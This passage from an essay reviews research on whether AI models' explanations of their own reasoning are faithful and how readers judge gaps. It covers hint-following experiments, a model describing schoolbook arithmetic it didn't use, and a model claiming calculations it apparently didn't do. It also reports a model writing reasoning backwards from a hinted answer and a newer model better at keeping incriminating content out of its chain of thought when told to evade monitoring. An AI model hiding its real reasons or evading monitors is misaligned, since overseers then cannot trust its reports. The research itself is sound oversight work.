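Nobody appears to have shown people the same interpretability explanation with and without a causal gap and asked how complete each version seemed. We can therefore only use experiments on other topics to infer how overseers would respond.

Those experiments suggest that overseers would notice error nodes more easily than steps a figure skips. People readily overlook missing steps in a familiar process, but they gave low ratings to a single link about the unfamiliar Zindo. Hardly anyone is familiar with the inside of a language model, so overseers might be as critical of a circuit as participants were of that link.

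The labels in a diagram could affect how complete an explanation seems. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model completes a sentence about the sport that Michael Jordan plays. A box labelled "Michael Jordan" leads to features related to basketball, which promote the word "basketball". The connection seems obvious to readers who know that Jordan played basketball, even though they don't know how the model stores or retrieves that fact. Familiar labels might therefore lead people to fill in missing steps with what they know about the world and believe that they have understood the steps in the model. If the same boxes had only numbers, the explanation would contain just as much of the mechanism but would probably seem far less complete.

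The same example has a second path, in which the words "plays" and "sport" promote the names of sports in general. Suppressing either path had a large effect on the answer. Korman and Khemlani found that people rated chains as more complete than common effects, so a diagram showing only the path from Jordan to basketball might seem more complete than one showing both paths. This is far from certain, because the second path narrows the answer to sports while the first picks the sport, and people often prefer an explanation with two causes when both contribute to the outcome.

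Experience would probably matter too. An interpretability researcher knows that attribution graphs don't explain attention, and so can ask how the model chose 1945 even though the graph shows no gap. An overseer who has seen only the finished graph would have no cue to ask this.

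## Models' accounts of their own behaviour: causes left out and how readers judge them

Most people who use an AI model see its answer and often the model's own explanation, in ordinary language, of how it got there. They never see a graph of its inner workings. The explanation resembles what a person might write, so readers can judge it by what they know about human reasoning, which may not apply to the model.

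### Reasoning written before an answer and explanations given after it

Some models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A language model produces each piece of text from the text before it, so this reasoning is part of the input to the answer and can help cause it. An explanation that a model writes when asked about an earlier answer can't have helped cause that answer. It may still be accurate, but the model has to reconstruct what it did.

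Reasoning written before the answer isn't always faithful either, since a model can settle on an answer and then write steps that lead to it. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that this is mainly a danger on easy tasks. On a hard enough task, a model can't succeed without writing down its working, so at least some of the real reasoning has to appear in the text.

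Users often can't read a model's reasoning itself. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of it. A summary can skip steps, or connect steps that the reasoning left unconnected, and the reader can't tell.

### A sound method that the model didn't use

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along separate paths, one for the last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. But according to Anthropic's summary of the research, when the model is asked how it got 95, it describes the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5 and carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

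Each step of this account leads to the next, with no marked gap, and the sum is right. The account describes a different process from the real one from beginning to end, rather than leaving out one stage and joining up the rest, so it has no skipped step either. On Korman and Khemlani's theory, it can omit the decisive cause and still seem complete because it fits easily into one mental model.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method for doing arithmetic internally. The model might also have interpreted the question as asking how one adds 36 and 59. The schoolbook method is a complete answer for a child who wants to learn addition, and misleads only someone who wants to know why this model produced 95. The model's own method partly overlaps with the schoolbook one, whose first step is also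 to work out the last digit separately.

Anthropic describes two worse cases. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of one. This is weaker evidence than the addition case, because their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and could have missed the calculation. In the other case, the researchers gave the model a hint about the answer, and it sometimes worked backwards from that answer to find steps that would lead to it, although its written reasoning ran from the steps to the answer.

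### Planting a cause and looking for it in the account

Tracing a model's inner workings takes hours even for a short prompt. It is faster to add a possible cause to the prompt and see whether the model mentions it. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model picks B, they check whether its explanation mentions the professor.

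Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), these models often failed to mention the hints that had swayed them, and mentioned some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time.

Young then tested 12 models that anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1, on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

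| Where words connected with the hint appeared | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 48 | 0.5% |
| In neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have seen the hint mentioned in about a third of these cases, and someone who read the reasoning in almost nine in ten. When models followed a professor's opinion, they mentioned it in both the reasoning and the answer 58.8% of the time. When the hint was information they shouldn't have had, such as a leaked answer, they most often mentioned it only in the reasoning (62.7%). The results varied even more between models than between kinds of hint. GPT-OSS-120B didn't use any of the words in its 819 visible answers, though they appeared in 93% of its reasoning.

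These figures are rough. Words on Young's list such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" can appear in any reasoning, especially long reasoning, and a response can mention a hint without identifying it as the reason for the answer. Some of the models may also have chosen the hinted answer by mistake rather than because of the hint. If a question has three wrong options and a model's errors fall evenly among them, a third of its errors will match the hint by chance. Young also notes that changing how responses are classified can shift the measured faithfulness rate by up to 30 percentage points. A very short answer leaves out nearly everything, so leaving out the hint isn't necessarily concealment.

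Even so, the method shows how an explanation can omit a decisive cause without a visible gap in the reasoning. A model that follows a hint in a chemistry question can give a chemical argument for the hinted option, with nothing in the argument to show that the hint was left out.

Models may be able to recognise some of their own bad reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined cases where models took plainly illogical steps without admitting it. In a separate session, Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked a step as clearly illogical in all 13 of its responses where people had confirmed such an error. The paper suggests that the strongest models are aware of these errors. But Claude also marked a step as illogical in 40 of its other 56 responses, so its success on the 13 is only weak evidence that it can tell illogical steps from sound ones.

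Newer models may be better at leaving information out of their stated reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. These findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, so they are better evidence of what it can omit than of what it usually omits.

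### Whether readers notice what is missing

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, came close to testing whether people notice causal gaps in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw a picture, a short scenario, a moral verdict and a model's reasoning for the verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound, but in the rest the researchers had either removed an important premise or step, or added a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

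| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Important step removed | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail added | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People were much worse at catching omissions than the other errors, though they still reported an error 24 percentage points more often when a step was missing than when the reasoning was sound. Others may have noticed the missing step but not thought of it as an error, since nobody asked them whether the reasoning was complete. Park and colleagues suggest that readers may instead have thought the missing steps were too obvious to need stating, as one would expect if people fill in gaps from what they know.

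Confident wording made errors harder to catch. Participants reported an error 40.5% of the time when the reasoning used words like "definitely" and 47.0% when it was neutral, though they trusted the system equally in both cases. Those who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 against 3.23), while those who caught one trusted it far less (1.99). People who already distrusted the system may have looked harder for errors, so catching an error may not explain the whole difference in trust.

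Readers may also misjudge the steps that a model does include. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took the reasoning of two models on 15 easy maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence after each deletion. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause of it. Then 80 people answered 50 questions by trying to pick the one sentence out of four that had this effect. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. On the 25 questions where at least half agreed on an answer, the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time.

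One of the questions suggests a milder reading of this result. In the problem, James runs sprints of 60 metres. The later sentence in the model's reasoning is "Each sprint is 60 meters". One of the four options is an earlier sentence that gives the same distance, but the correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting the sentence with the distance made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the distance in the problem. The same difficulty arises with backup parts in a circuit, where removing one of two sufficient causes changes nothing.

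Levy and colleagues showed that people can't tell which sentences in a model's reasoning affect the wording of later ones. They didn't test whether people can tell what determined the final answer. Participants scored higher on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than on reasoning by Qwen3-32B (20.9%).

### Whether explanations help readers judge the answer

An overseer may care less about how a model reached its answer than about whether the answer is right. A longer explanation can make people more confident in an answer without helping them judge whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people answers from three older models, with explanations written afterwards. Some explanations were long (typically 64 to 115 words), some were short (24 to 34 words), and some stated only the answer and the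 model's confidence in it.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. They also measured how often people rated a right answer above a wrong one. The rate was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, where guessing would give 0.5. The extra text raised confidence without making it more accurate, though most participants knew little about the topics and may have been unable to check the longer explanations.

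Palod and colleagues compared different kinds of self-report. They gave people with a high-school education difficult science and maths problems, each with an answer from DeepSeek-R1, and paid them for correctly judging whether the answer was right. Half the answers were wrong. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Explanations rated helpful |
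|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Participants rated the one-sided arguments as the most helpful explanations for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, above the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided arguments after seeing DeepSeek-R1's answers, so it couldn't report how DeepSeek-R1 had reached them.

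Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures support this better for the arguments, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points but did not change acceptance of wrong ones, which suggests that it informed people a little. The groups were so small that either pattern could be partly due to chance.

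### Predicting answers to changed inputs

If readers' impressions are unreliable, an overseer needs a test that doesn't depend on them. One such test is counterfactual simulatability, which measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. It resembles the prediction test that Barez and colleagues suggest for interpretability explanations.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a procedure in which a predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and guesses how the model will answer the changed version. The predictor then sees the model's explanation of its original answer and guesses again. Without the first guess, an explanation could get credit for predictions that the predictor would have got right without it. The predictor may be a person or another model, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations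 Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both.

The test can expose an omission that leaves no gap in the explanation. Suppose a model follows a hint to option B but gives only a chemical argument for it. If the researchers then move the hint to C, a reader who believes the explanation will still predict B, but the model will answer C. The test exposes the omission only if the change affects the omitted cause. If the researchers only reword the question, the hint still points to B, so the reader's prediction comes true and the explanation passes.

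The results also depend on the predictor. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five models as predictors, from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Explanations from two ordinary models did not help the predictors. After those two models were trained further, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse at predicting. The trained models' explanations contained specific and confident claims about what would change their behaviour, and these claims were often wrong.

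The same explanation can help a weak predictor and mislead a strong one. Suppose it points to the right prediction 65% of the time. Following it would raise a weak predictor's accuracy from 55% to 65%, but lower a strong predictor's from 80% to 65%. A simulatability score therefore depends on both the explanation and the kind of reader. The readers in this study were models, so the results don't show whether the explanations would help or mislead a human overseer.

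Simulatability can't distinguish between two methods that give the same answers. Someone who believes that Claude adds 36 and 58 by carrying the 1 will correctly predict its answer, because the method Claude actually uses also gives 94. The explanation would fail only if the model made a mistake that the schoolbook method couldn't produce. So an explanation can predict behaviour well on every input anyone tries and still omit the process behind it. This doesn't matter if the overseer only needs the predictions, but it may matter if the two methods give different answers on some new kind of input.

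### Checking for the steps that the answer needs

Emmons and colleagues propose a different measure, coverage, which is whether the written reasoning contains all the steps a person would need to reach the model's answer. A language model scores the reasoning from 0 (none of the steps) to 4 (all of them). They illustrate this by calculating the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 3 and 4. Reasoning that contains only the step √25 = 5 scores 2. Reasoning that also shows how 3² + 4² makes 25, but omits Pythagoras' theorem, scores 3. Adding the theorem raises the score to 4.

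Coverage scores can reveal marked gaps and skipped steps if the answer needs the missing steps. When Emmons and colleagues deleted important steps from good reasoning, the scores fell, although the remaining text was usually still easy to read. On hard tasks with unaltered reasoning, five models averaged between 95% and 99% of the maximum score. Some of the lower scores were justified. For example, Qwen3 235B sometimes seemed to guess at a crucial step and hide the guess.

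The main limitation is that coverage compares the reasoning with what the problem requires, not with what the model did. The schoolbook account of 36 + 59 contains every step needed to reach 95, so it would get full marks. Emmons and colleagues wouldn't use the measure on such an easy sum, and they explicitly distinguish coverage from faithfulness. They assume that a model has to write down its working to solve a hard problem. A hint undermines this assumption by letting the model get the answer without solving the problem.

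Coverage would also miss all the cases that Young studied, because Emmons and colleagues score only correct answers and the hints in Young's cases had led to wrong ones. Emmons and colleagues exclude wrong answers because a struggling model may write confused reasoning for reasons unrelated to openness. If a hint had pointed to the right answer instead, a full derivation would score 4 whether the model had used the derivation or copied the hint.

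The scoring model may also fill in gaps much as people do. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that its abilities affect which written steps it looks for. A capable scorer may overlook a missing step that it can easily infer but an overseer couldn't.

Using both the coverage and simulatability tests would help, because they miss different problems. Coverage would detect reasoning that predicts the answer without deriving it. Simulatability would detect a full derivation that the model didn't follow, as long as some change to the input made the model's answer differ from the derivation's. The schoolbook account of addition could still pass both tests even if the model added the numbers another way.

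### When a visible gap is a useful warning

An overseer without time for either test might accept only the self-reports that seem to have no gaps. Whether this works depends on which reports have visible gaps, as an invented example shows.

Suppose an overseer receives 100 reports, and 40 of them omit the decisive cause. Thirty of those 40 seem to have no gaps, and so do 30 of the other 60. If the overseer accepts only the 60 reports that seem to have no gaps, half of the accepted reports omit the decisive cause, compared with 40% of all the reports. This could happen if models give tidy accounts when they make them up, but include false starts and steps they can't explain when they describe what they did.

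If p is the share of all reports that omit the decisive cause, a is the share of those that read as gapless, and b is the share of the other reports that read as gapless, then the share of accepted reports with the omission is

pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

This is lower than p only when a is lower than b, that is, when reports that omit the decisive cause are less likely than the others to look gapless. In the example, a is 75% and b is 50%, so the rule does harm, and it would do so no matter how common the omission was.

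Park and colleagues measured rates that can be used in the formula. Readers found no error in 60.6% of the reasoning with a step removed and in 84.5% of the sound reasoning. Models given a list of error types to look for caught 79% of the omissions and wrongly objected to 20% of the sound reasoning. When told to look for omissions in particular, they caught 90% but wrongly objected to 50%. The table applies these rates to the same 100 invented reports.

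| How many reports seem gapless | Of the 40 with the omission | Of the other 60 | Share of accepted reports with the omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Equally likely in both groups | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Less likely with the omission | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Human readers' rates | 24.2 | 50.7 | 32% |
| Models with a list of errors | 8.4 | 48 | 15% |
| Models told to look for omissions | 4 | 30 | 12% |

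At the human readers' rates, the rule reduces the share of accepted reports that omit the decisive cause from 40% to 32%. It rejects about 25 of the 100 reports, and 63% of those omit the cause, so a visible gap is a real warning. Only about 9 of the 60 reports that include the cause are rejected, but about 24 of the 40 that omit it are still accepted. Models told to look for omissions reject nearly all of the reports that omit the cause, but also half of those that include it.

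These rates apply to omissions that researchers made by deleting a step from sound reasoning, which can leave a visible break. When a model follows a hint and then argues for the answer on other grounds, its report may have no such break. If readers objected to such reports as often as to sound ones, a and b would be equal and the rule would have no effect. If the made-up arguments read more smoothly than honest ones, the rule would do harm, as in the original example. Nobody appears to have measured how free of gaps such reports seem to readers, so we don't know which case is closer to the truth.

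The results of Palod and colleagues give some further support to treating visible flaws as warnings. Calculations from their published percentages show that people who found the model's reasoning helpful accepted 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones. People who found it unhelpful accepted 53% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones. People therefore judged answers much better when the reasoning seemed poor to them. But they rated the reasoning after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer. Unhelpful reasoning was also a weak sign of a wrong answer, since 56% of the answers with unhelpful reasoning were wrong, compared with 45% of those with helpful reasoning.

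A model's explanation can also signal a weakness by expressing uncertainty. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people were less confident in an answer when its explanation began with a statement of uncertainty. This improved their judgments only if the uncertainty was warranted. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the researchers kept only the explanations whose stated certainty matched the model's internal probability for its answer.

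Visible gaps are useful for the same reason, but they would stop being useful if developers trained models to write reports without them. Emmons and colleagues advise against training models to score well on coverage, because a measure tends to become less reliable once it is a target. An overseer who had relied on the gaps couldn't tell whether a model trained to avoid them was describing more of what it did or only writing more smoothly.
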